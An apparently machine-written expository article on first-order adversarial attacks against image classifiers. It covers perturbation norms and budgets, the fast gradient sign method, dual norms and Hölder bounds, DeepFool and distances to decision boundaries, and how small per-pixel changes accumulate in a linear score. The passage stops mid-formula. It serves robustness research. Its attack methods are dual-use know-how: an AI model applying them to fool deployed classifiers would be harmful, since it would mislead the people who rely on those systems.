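# First-order adversarial attacks: dual norms, projected gradient ascent, and why small changes to every coordinate can move a model's score a long way

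## Scores, gradients and perturbation budgets

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model's answer wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner once someone adds a pattern of noise too faint to see. In a first-order attack, the attacker computes that pattern from derivatives, which measure how much the model's output would rise or fall if each pixel value changed slightly.

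CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a WideResNet-28-10, a common type of image network, correctly labels 94.78% of its test images. When an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3%, the network's accuracy falls to 0%. A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of images it still labels correctly under a given attack and limit. Models trained to resist such attacks do better. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 98 of them from a public leaderboard. At the same limit, their robust accuracy averages 53.44%, and the best reaches 75.28%.

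### Score, margin and loss

A classifier computes one number for each class, the logit of that class, and returns the class with the largest logit. The word *score* covers any single number of this kind that a model computes from all the input coordinates and then compares with a threshold or with other scores. A logit is a score, and so is the difference between two logits. The simplest score is a weighted sum,

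s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where x is the list of d input values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a model of this form to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Every pixel has a weight, and the sign of the total decides the digit. A deep network puts many layers of arithmetic between the pixels and the score, but it too ends in scores.

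The *margin* is how far the score lies on the correct side of the threshold. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1 and a threshold of zero, the margin is y·s(x). A margin of 3 means the answer is correct by three units of score, and a margin of −1 means it is wrong. With more classes, the margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits. Because the margin is in units of score, it doesn't measure how far the input is from getting a different answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls that distance the local robust radius, which is the size of the smallest change to x that alters the label.

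Training reduces a related number, the *loss*, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 1.31 at a margin of −1, so lowering the margin is equivalent to raising the loss. With ten classes, the loss no longer determines the margin. A loss below log 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct answer, since the correct class then has more than half the probability, and a loss above log 10 (2.30) guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, the label can be right or wrong.

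The *input gradient*, g, is the vector of derivatives of the score or the loss with respect to each input coordinate. For the weighted sum, the gradient of the score is w for every image, but for a deep network it varies from image to image. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, computes g in a single backward pass. As Mądry and colleagues explain, an attack is much like training, except that it adjusts the image and holds the model's parameters fixed.

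A colour image has three coordinates per pixel, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 coordinates. Networks commonly take ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 coordinates. The input gradient has one entry for each coordinate.

### Measuring a small change

The attacker's change is a vector δ, the *perturbation*, with one entry per coordinate, and the model receives x + δ. Calling δ small requires a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a vector. Suppose an image had only two coordinates and the attacker raised one by 3 brightness levels and lowered the other by 4. The three common norms give three different sizes:

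| Norm | Definition | Size of δ = (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute values, \|δ₁\| + … + \|δ_d\| | 7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value of any coordinate | 4 |

The *budget* ε is the largest size a perturbation may have, and the ε-ball is the set of all perturbations within the budget. With two coordinates, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its points on the axes, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes. For the same ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square. Their boundaries meet only at the four points where one coordinate has changed by ε and the other has not changed.

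With more coordinates the square becomes a cube, and its corners are far from its center. A corner is a perturbation that moves every coordinate by exactly ε, so its Euclidean length is ε√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, this length is 1.74, about 55 times ε.

A budget therefore means little without its norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the leaderboard that Bunzel drew on, uses two budgets for the same CIFAR-10 images, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can use all of it on one coordinate and move that coordinate by half its range. Spreading the budget evenly over all 3,072 coordinates moves each by about 0.009, or 2.3/255. An attacker with the ℓ∞ budget can't move any coordinate by more than 8/255, but can move all of them that far at once, which produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

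### Why images get a limit per coordinate

Goodfellow and colleagues justified their use of the ℓ∞ norm by how computers store pictures. An ordinary digital image uses 8 bits for each colour value, which gives 256 levels spaced 1/255 of the range apart. If every entry of δ is smaller in magnitude than that spacing, the file cannot record the change, and a classifier should not respond to it. This condition limits each coordinate separately, as a bound on the ℓ∞ norm does.

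The argument applies only to changes smaller than one level. Goodfellow and colleagues' ImageNet demonstration used ε = 0.007, which they matched to the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding. A budget of 8/255 is eight levels, which any image file can record, so the argument does not cover it. That budget is a convention. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers, assuming that changes of that size do not alter the true label, and set 4/255 for ImageNet. The earlier papers offer little support for these choices. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 of them and found 27 that measured attacks with a pixel norm. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

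It does not match human perception, and neither does any other pixel norm. Sen and colleagues asked people to strengthen a change to a photograph until they could just notice it, and analysed the responses of 42 participants. Two of the changes each altered 288 red values in a picture of a cat, one at random places and the other around the eyes. Every ℓp norm gives these two changes the same size when they are equally strong, but the median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37. Norms can also overstate changes that people can hardly detect. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which can be a large change in an ℓp norm.

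Whether people can see a perturbation of 8/255 depends on the image and the pattern. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that its attacks at this budget produce an average difference of 0.067 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, compared with 0.074 for cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it. The changes were perceptible on close inspection in a minority of the attacked images. In a study from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some images had been tampered with flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at a budget of 8 levels and 42% at 16. Most papers use the word "imperceptible", which is roughly fair at 8/255 but not strictly true.

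Budgets vary with the dataset. The images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the digits after much larger changes, so budgets of 0.25 or 0.3 are common. Budgets above 0.5 are not useful because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker can then turn any picture into a uniform grey.

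The ℓ∞ ball is still used despite all this, probably because it is simple to state and to optimise over. It is also an undemanding test. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

### The attacker's problem

Given an image x with correct label y, and a model with loss L, the attacker's task is to choose δ so as to

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

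The second condition keeps x + δ a valid image. A coordinate already at 0 can only go up, and one at 1 can only go down, so for real pictures some sides of the cube are shorter than 2ε. The permitted set is still a box, because both conditions apply to each coordinate separately. Each δᵢ can range from the larger of −ε and −xᵢ to the smaller of ε and 1 − xᵢ.

The attacker wants the model to output a wrong label, but the label is a poor guide for a search because it stays constant over whole regions of input space and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The loss varies continuously and rises as the probability of the correct class falls, so the attacker can follow its gradient instead. Mądry and colleagues treat maximising the loss over a permitted set of perturbations as the general form of an attack, with the ℓ∞ ball as one of many possible sets.

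Nobody can solve the problem exactly for large networks. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy over ℓp balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Every practical attack approximates the solution. If an attack fails on an image, a harmful δ may still exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

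A *first-order* attack looks for an approximate solution using only the values and gradients of the loss. A second-order method would also use second derivatives, but for an ImageNet-sized input these form a matrix with about 23 billion entries. In a zero-order attack, the attacker submits inputs and sees only the outputs.

Computing the exact gradient requires the model's parameters, so the standard setting is *white-box*, meaning that the attacker knows the model completely. Many real attackers know far less, but the assumption still suits measurement because they have no options that a white-box attacker lacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, recommends that researchers state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the problem above, the attacker's goal is a wrong label, the attacker knows the whole model, and the perturbation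 must stay within the ε-ball. The checklist also recommends that researchers justify any ℓp bound. Judging by the survey by Sen and colleagues, most papers had not done so.

### From slow optimisation to one gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the first such inputs for deep networks and named them "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label, then looked for the δ of smallest Euclidean length that makes the network return it, with x + δ still a valid image. That problem was too hard to solve directly, so they minimised c times the size of δ plus the loss for the chosen label, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) recounts, they also had to search for the right c, and each new value meant another optimisation.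 The method was slow, but it worked on every network they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought a small network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%. Researchers still pose the smallest-perturbation problem, for instance in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), to trace how accuracy falls as the budget grows. A year after the 2013 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the budget instead of the label and replaced the search with a single computation of the input gradient, which they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

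## The dual norm and the strongest direction

FGSM solves a simplified problem exactly. Near x, the attacker replaces the score or the loss with its *linearisation*, which is its value at x plus g·δ, where g is the input gradient and g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. The value at x doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as the budget allows.

The *dual norm* of g is the largest value that g·δ takes over all perturbations of norm at most 1. With a budget of ε, every perturbation can be ε times as long, so the largest value is ε times the dual norm. The original norm measures perturbations and the dual norm measures gradients, and the two usually differ. For the ℓp norms, the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where

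1/p + 1/q = 1.

This rule pairs ℓ∞ with ℓ1, ℓ4 with ℓ4/3, and ℓ2 with itself.

With two coordinates, the perturbations that share a value of g·δ lie on a straight line perpendicular to g, and the value rises as the line moves in the direction of g. The best perturbation is the last point of the ball that the line touches, so it depends on the ball's shape. It is a corner of the ℓ∞ square, the point of the ℓ2 disc in the direction of g, or a tip of the ℓ1 diamond on the axis where the gradient component is largest in magnitude.

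### Proof by Hölder's inequality

Hölder's inequality puts a ceiling on the gain:

|g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p.

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the proof uses the inequality ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q, which holds for non-negative a and b because the logarithm is concave. We apply it to each coordinate with a = |δᵢ|/‖δ‖_p and b = |gᵢ|/‖g‖_q, then add up the results. The terms a^p sum to 1 and so do the terms b^q, so the right-hand side is 1/p + 1/q = 1. The left-hand side is Σ|gᵢδᵢ| / (‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p), so g·δ ≤ Σ|gᵢδᵢ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p. The two end cases follow directly. Under ℓ∞ each |δᵢ| is at most ε, so the sum is at most ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). Under ℓ1 the |δᵢ| add up to at most ε, so the sum is at most ε times the largest |gᵢ|.

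No perturbation within the budget can therefore gain more than ε‖g‖_q. To show that this is the maximum, it remains to find one that gains exactly that much. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give the formula:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1).

The perturbation δ stays within the budget because p(q−1) = q. Raising |δᵢ| to the power p gives ε^p |gᵢ|^q / ‖g‖_q^q, and these terms sum to ε^p, so ‖δ‖_p is exactly ε. Each product gᵢδᵢ equals ε|gᵢ|^q / ‖g‖_q^(q−1), and these products sum to ε‖g‖_q^q / ‖g‖_q^(q−1) = ε‖g‖_q.

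The same argument works wherever a perturbation enters a problem only through one weighted sum. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) applies it to a method that summarises data by a few directions. The argument reduces a search over every coordinate of the perturbation to a search over a single number r, with |r| at most the budget times the dual norm of the weights.

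### The best perturbation under each norm

Suppose the gradient is g = (3, −1, 0.5) and the perturbation budget is ε = 0.1. Under ℓ∞, the attacker moves each coordinate by 0.1 in the direction of its derivative's sign and gains 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.45. Under ℓ2, the perturbation points along g, whose length is √(9 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 3.20, so the gain is about 0.32. Under ℓ1, the attacker puts the whole budget on the first coordinate and gains 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. The general formula covers the norms in between, such as ℓ4.

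| Norm of the budget | Best δ | δ in the example | Gain g·δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε·sign(g) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.45 |
| ℓ4 | general formula with q = 4/3 | (0.093, −0.065, 0.051) | 0.37 |
| ℓ2 | εg/‖g‖₂ | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | 0.32 |
| ℓ1 | ε·sign(gᵢ) on the largest \|gᵢ\|, 0 elsewhere | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.30 |

The gains shrink down the table because, for the same ε, each ball fits inside the one above it. This doesn't make ℓ∞ attacks stronger in general, since ε can differ between norms. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, suggest multiplying the ℓ∞ budget by d^(1/p) to get an ℓp budget that keeps the typical change per pixel the same. With three coordinates, the ℓ2 budget becomes 0.173 and the ℓ1 budget 0.3, which raises the gains to 0.55 and 0.90 and reverses the order.

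The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can point in quite different directions. Mehouachi and Jabari calculate that the cosine of the angle between them is ‖g‖₁/(‖g‖₂√d) when no derivative is zero. In the example the cosine is 0.81 and the angle is about 36°. The angle would be zero if all the derivatives had the same magnitude, and close to 89° for a CIFAR-10 image with almost all of its gradient in one coordinate.

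When the gradient has zeros or ties, more than one perturbation can be optimal. If gᵢ = 0, coordinate i adds nothing to the sum, so under ℓ∞ any δᵢ between −ε and ε is equally good. The usual convention, sign(0) = 0, leaves that coordinate unchanged. Under ℓ1, if two coordinates tie for the largest |gᵢ|, the attacker can split the budget between them in any proportion. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, a nonzero gradient has only one best perturbation, which doesn't change coordinates with a zero derivative. If the whole gradient is zero, no perturbation gains anything to first order.

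Under ℓ∞, a tiny change in a derivative near zero can reverse a full-sized step, because the best δᵢ jumps from −ε to ε as gᵢ rises through zero. Mehouachi and Jabari note that this jump disappears for any finite p, and they use ℓp with a large p as a smooth substitute for ℓ∞. By their formula, a coordinate whose derivative is one hundredth the size of the largest moves 1% as far as the coordinate with the largest derivative under ℓ2, 22% as far under ℓ4, 86% as far under ℓ32, and equally far under ℓ∞.

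Pixel values in real images must stay between 0 and 1, which can shorten a step. Suppose the first coordinate in the example starts at 0.95 and the other two at 0.5. Under ℓ∞, the attacker moves the first coordinate up by 0.05 and the others by the full 0.1, for a gain of 0.30. Clipping the sign step to the pixel range is still optimal because the coordinates don't compete for the budget. Under ℓ1, the coordinates share the budget, so the attacker uses 0.05 on the first coordinate and the remaining 0.05 on the second, for a gain of 0.20.

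This matters in practice because ℓ1 budgets for images are large. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, use ε = 12 for CIFAR-10, where no coordinate can change by more than 1. The best step therefore takes the coordinates in decreasing order of the size of their derivatives and moves each to the end of its range until the budget runs out. At this budget, their lower bound on the expected number of changed coordinates is 18.5, and they report that the number often exceeds 24. Earlier attacks ignored the pixel range when choosing a direction. Some of them moved a fixed number of top coordinates because putting the whole budget on one coordinate makes slow progress over a few steps. Croce and Hein's calculation supports this rule of thumb.

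### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM is the ℓ∞ case with g as the gradient of a network's loss. The attacked image is

x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

After backpropagation computes the derivatives, the attack raises each coordinate by ε if its derivative is positive and lowers it by ε if its derivative is negative. Only the signs matter, so multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change the perturbation. CleverHans, a library of attacks, extends the method to other norms and drops "sign" from the name, calling it the Fast Gradient Method.

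Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state in a corresponding lemma that, to first order, an ℓp attack of size ε raises the loss L by ε‖∂L‖_q, where ∂L is the gradient with respect to the input. They stress that the dual norm appears only because the attacker chooses δ using the gradient. In the example with three coordinates, the gains at the eight corners of the cube average zero, and the attacker picks the corner that gives 0.45.

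The lemma describes the linearisation, which only approximates the network's loss. FGSM also tries just one corner of the cube. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) lists this as the main limitation of FGSM, which is fast because it computes only one gradient, but always moves by the fixed amount ε and leaves the rest of the cube unexplored.

### When the answer is exact

A linear score s(x) = w·x + b equals its own linearisation, so a perturbation of ℓp size ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖_q. With two classes, the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. Under ℓ∞, this perturbation is −εy·sign(w), which is the one FGSM computes.

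The new margin is exact, but the lemma only approximates the change in loss, because the loss is a curved function of the margin. For w = (3, −1, 0.5), a margin of 3 and ε = 0.1, the attack lowers the margin to 2.55. The loss rises by 0.027, compared with the lemma's estimate of 0.021.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on a classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. With ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The score's gradient is the same for every image, so every 3 received the same pattern of changes, set by the sign of each weight, and every 7 received the negative of that pattern. This pattern is the most damaging one possible under this budget, but Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person wouldn't readily connect it with the difference between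 a 3 and a 7.

No better attack exists in this experiment, which is usually hard to know. The experiment shows that even a simple, shallow model can be vulnerable. It doesn't show how a deep network behaves, because a deep network's gradient changes from one input to another.

### The distance to a decision boundary

The same result also gives the smallest budget that can change a label. A perturbation of ℓp size r lowers the margin of a linear classifier by at most r‖w‖_q, and the best direction achieves this. To bring a positive margin down to zero, the attacker therefore needs

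r = margin / ‖w‖_q.

This is the ℓp distance from x to the decision boundary, and for a linear classifier it equals what Zhao calls the local robust radius. Dividing by ‖w‖_q removes the arbitrary scale of the score. Doubling w and b doubles every margin but doesn't move the boundary, so the distance stays the same.

Suppose again that w = (3, −1, 0.5), and that the margin is 0.36. The boundary is 0.080 away in ℓ∞, 0.112 in ℓ2 and 0.120 in ℓ1. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can change the label under the ℓ∞ budget but not under the other two. In the 3-versus-7 experiment, the 99% error rate means at least 99% of the digits were within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25 from the boundary or already on the wrong side.

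Whether δ succeeds depends only on w·δ. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states that, to fool the model on a correctly classified input, δ must push the score towards the boundary and |w·δ|/‖w‖_q must exceed the input's distance from the boundary. An attacker who uses a weaker direction can still succeed, but needs a larger perturbation.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the distance formula to construct an attack. Under ℓ2, the shortest path to a linear boundary is perpendicular to it, δ = −s(x)w/‖w‖₂². For a network, DeepFool linearises the scores, steps to the boundary of the linearised classifier, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Under ℓ∞, each step moves every coordinate by the same amount, which is |s(x)|/‖w‖₁ for two classes.

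On one CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations that DeepFool found had an average ℓ2 length of 2.3% of the image's length, against 12% for FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that FGSM is a coarse approximation, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. They measured both attacks in ℓ2, although FGSM chooses its direction for ℓ∞. For a linear score, the sign direction needs a longer ℓ2 step than the gradient direction, 1.23 times as long in the example with three coordinates. They also gave FGSM one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that changed 90% of the labels, while DeepFool fitted the size to each image. As a result, most images received a larger FGSM perturbation than was necessary to change their labels.

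### More than two classes

A linear classifier with several classes has a weight vector w_j and a constant b_j for each class j. Suppose that class c is correct. Class j overtakes it when the difference between their logits changes sign, and that difference is itself a linear score, with weights w_c − w_j. The distance formula applies to each rival class separately, and the smallest result is the distance to the nearest wrong label:

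the minimum over j ≠ c of (logit of c − logit of j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses this formula, as do Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The nearest rival needn't be the class with the second-largest logit, and it can change with the norm. Suppose class c has two rivals, A and B. The weights of A minus those of c are (3, −1, 0.5), and the weights of B minus those of c are (2, 2, 2). The logit of c exceeds that of A by 0.36 and that of B by 0.42.

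| Rival | Lead of class c | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.070 | 0.121 | 0.210 |

A has the second-largest logit and is nearer under ℓ2 and ℓ1, but B is nearer under ℓ∞.

Different perturbations are best for rivals A and B. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the best perturbation for A is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises A's score relative to c by 0.45 and B's by only 0.20. The best for B is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which raises B's relative score by 0.60 and A's by only 0.25. The two perturbations differ because lowering the second coordinate raises A's relative score but reduces B's. Under ℓ∞, a single δ is best for two rivals only if their difference vectors have no coordinate with opposite signs, which is unlikely with hundreds of pixels. Adding up the worst case for each class separately therefore overstates what an attacker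 can do, a point Goodfellow and colleagues also make about softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes. However, the attacker needs only one rival to overtake c, and can solve the linear problem for each rival in turn and keep the best result.

FGSM doesn't do this. It uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the difference vectors w_j − w_c, each multiplied by the probability that the model gives to class j. In the example, A has a probability of 0.30 and B has 0.28, so the gradient is about (1.45, 0.26, 0.71). All three signs are positive, so FGSM chooses the best perturbation for B, which succeeds. In other cases the sum can give a direction that isn't the best for any rival, so FGSM isn't exact even though every logit is linear. It still works well on such models. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of a softmax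 classifier on all ten digits to 99.9%, and its average confidence in its answers was 79.3%.

Hein and Andriushchenko extend the distance formula to nonlinear classifiers. At each point on the straight line from x to x + δ, Hölder's inequality limits the rate at which class j can catch up with class c to ‖δ‖_p times the ℓq norm of the difference between the two logits' gradients. Let M be the largest value of that norm within a distance R of x. Then class j can't overtake under any perturbation smaller than both R and class c's lead at x divided by M. This guarantee holds against every attack, first-order or not, and for a linear classifier with a large enough R, the bound equals the exact distance.

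For a deep network, M is hard to bound. Hein and Andriushchenko derived ℓ2 bounds for kernel methods, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples, and for networks with one hidden layer. They warn that the computation their technique requires grows rapidly with more layers. Restricting the bounds to a neighbourhood of x made them up to eight times smaller than bounds that hold over the whole input space.

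## Why many small changes add up in one score

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can shift a linear score by ε‖w‖₁ = ε|w₁| + … + ε|w_d|. Each term is small, but an image has thousands of them, and the attacker gives them all the same sign. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the total as εmn, where n is the number of coordinates and m is the average magnitude of a weight, and argued that many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output. This change is far larger than the effect of random noise of the same size, but it can be large or small relative to the score's ordinary variation.

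### Chosen signs and random signs

Suppose someone ignores the gradient and tosses a fair coin for each coordinate, moving it up by ε on heads and down by ε on tails. The expected change in the score is zero, because each product wᵢδᵢ is as likely to be ε|wᵢ| as −ε|wᵢ|. The variances of independent terms add, so the total change has variance ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²) and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂. Most of the random terms cancel, which the attacker avoids by choosing the direction of each move so that no term offsets another.

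With few coordinates, the best corner of the cube moves the score only slightly further than a typical one. For w = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the eight corners move the score by ±0.45, ±0.35, ±0.25 and ±0.15. The root mean square of these changes is 0.32, so the best corner moves the score 1.4 times as far as a typical one, and a random guess has a one in eight chance of picking it.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 coordinates. With ε = 8/255 and a score whose weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and scaled so that ‖w‖₂ = 1, random signs typically move the score by 0.031. The chosen signs move it by about 1.39, 44 times as far. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the probability that random signs move it that far is less than 1 in 10⁴²⁴.

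Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, even in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, a type of deep network, on handwritten digits after shifting every pixel up or down by 0.25 at random. FGSM with the same budget still produced an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training with noise drawn evenly from the range −0.25 to 0.25 gave an error rate of 90.4%. They point out that both kinds of noise have an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so the noise often has almost no effect on the score.

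Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, drew noise uniformly from a cube around an image and enlarged the cube until 1.5% of the draws changed the label. For a linear score, they proved that the cube size needed is the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary times ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the image. They fitted the constant on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then used it unchanged for VGG-19, a deep network for ImageNet photographs, and the predictions were close in both cases. By their formula, the noise must be about 11 times the boundary distance for a 784-pixel digit and about 160 times for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

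The formula also predicts how coarsely one can round pixel values before the label changes, since rounding errors behave much like random noise. In a test on 8,000 photographs, most kept their label with only about 3 bits per value, or eight levels instead of 256. The distortion was obvious and far larger than an attacker would need to change the label.

### Scores that use few or many coordinates

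The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ measures how much the attacker gains by choosing the signs. It can't be below 1, because squaring ‖w‖₁ gives the sum of the squared weights plus cross terms that are never negative. It equals 1 when a single weight is nonzero. Hölder's inequality with p = q = 2, applied to the magnitudes |wᵢ| and a list of d ones, gives the upper limit

‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂,

with equality when all the weights have the same magnitude. If k weights are equal in magnitude and the rest are zero, the ratio is √k, whatever the size of the image. For Gaussian weights, the average magnitude is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation, so the ratio is close to √(2d/π). Franceschi and colleagues proved this limit for a weight vector that points in a random direction.

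The table gives the largest shift in the score for ε = 8/255 and ‖w‖₂ = 1. Changing every coordinate by ε with a random sign typically shifts the score by 0.031 in every case.

| Weights | ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | Shift at d = 3,072 | Shift at d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nonzero weight | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 100 equal weights, the rest zero | 10 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian weights | √(2d/π) | 1.39 | 9.7 |
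| All equal in magnitude | √d | 1.74 | 12.2 |

Extra coordinates help the attacker only if the score uses them, which it tends to do after ordinary training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that a standard linear classifier for MNIST gives weight even to pixels that are only weakly correlated with the label.

The values in the last column depend on ‖w‖₂ staying at 1 as the image grows. Goodfellow and colleagues instead held the average weight magnitude m fixed, so their shift grows in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d, because networks start training with weights that shrink as 1/√d. Experiments are needed to find out how the shift scales in trained networks.

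### The average of all pixels

When a score is the average of an image's d coordinates, every weight is 1/d, so ‖w‖₁ = 1. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most ε can therefore raise or lower the score by at most ε, however many coordinates there are. At ε = 8/255, the largest shift is about 0.031.

However, the average may vary very little. Suppose the coordinates are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard deviation of their average is then 0.25/√d, which is 0.0045 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the attacker's shift of 0.031 is about 7 standard deviations. Ordinary variation would raise the average that far in about one in a trillion images. At d = 150,528, the same shift is 49 standard deviations.

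Real pixels aren't independent, since a bright photograph tends to be bright in most places. If every pair of coordinates has correlation ρ, and each coordinate has standard deviation σ, the variance of the average is

σ² (1/d + (1 − 1/d)ρ).

Only the first term shrinks toward zero as d grows. With ρ = 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.125 at either image size, and the shift is only 0.25 standard deviations. The average of the 3,072 correlated coordinates varies as much as the average of four independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the shift for a CIFAR-10 image from 7 standard deviations to 1.2.

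Correlation between pixels doesn't protect every score. If half of the coordinates have weight 1/d and the other half −1/d, the score measures a contrast between two sets of pixels. With the same images and budget as before, the attacker raises the first set and lowers the second, which again shifts the score by ε. But variation shared by all the pixels cancels out, so the score's standard deviation is σ√((1 − ρ)/d), or 0.0039 with ρ = 0.25. The shift is 8 standard deviations, slightly more than with independent pixels.

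For any linear score, the variance is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ. Dividing the largest shift by the standard deviation gives the *shift-to-spread ratio*,

ε‖w‖₁ / √(wᵀΣw).

If each coordinate can change by at most ε, a linear score w·x can change by at most ε‖w‖₁. The ratio of this maximum change to the score's standard deviation across the data stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a nonzero constant. For independent coordinates with the same standard deviation σ, the ratio equals ε/σ times ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. In general, it is large when the score depends on many coordinates through a combination that varies little across the data.

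### Shift, spread and margin

A large shift-to-spread ratio doesn't guarantee that the label changes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give an example with square pictures that each contain one vertical or horizontal line. They add a small constant a to every pixel of the vertical pictures and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can then ignore the direction of the line and add up the pixels, and it labels every picture correctly however small a is. Pictures in the same class all have the same sum, so the spread within a class is zero and the ratio is infinite for any budget. Yet whether the labels change depends on the margin, so an attack with ε below a changes none of them, while one with ε above a changes them all.

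If the inputs follow Gaussian distributions, one formula combines all three quantities. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, consider two equally common classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. For the score w·x, the share of inputs that the best ℓ∞ attack can turn into errors, including those already wrong, is

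Φ̄( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / √(wᵀΣw) ),

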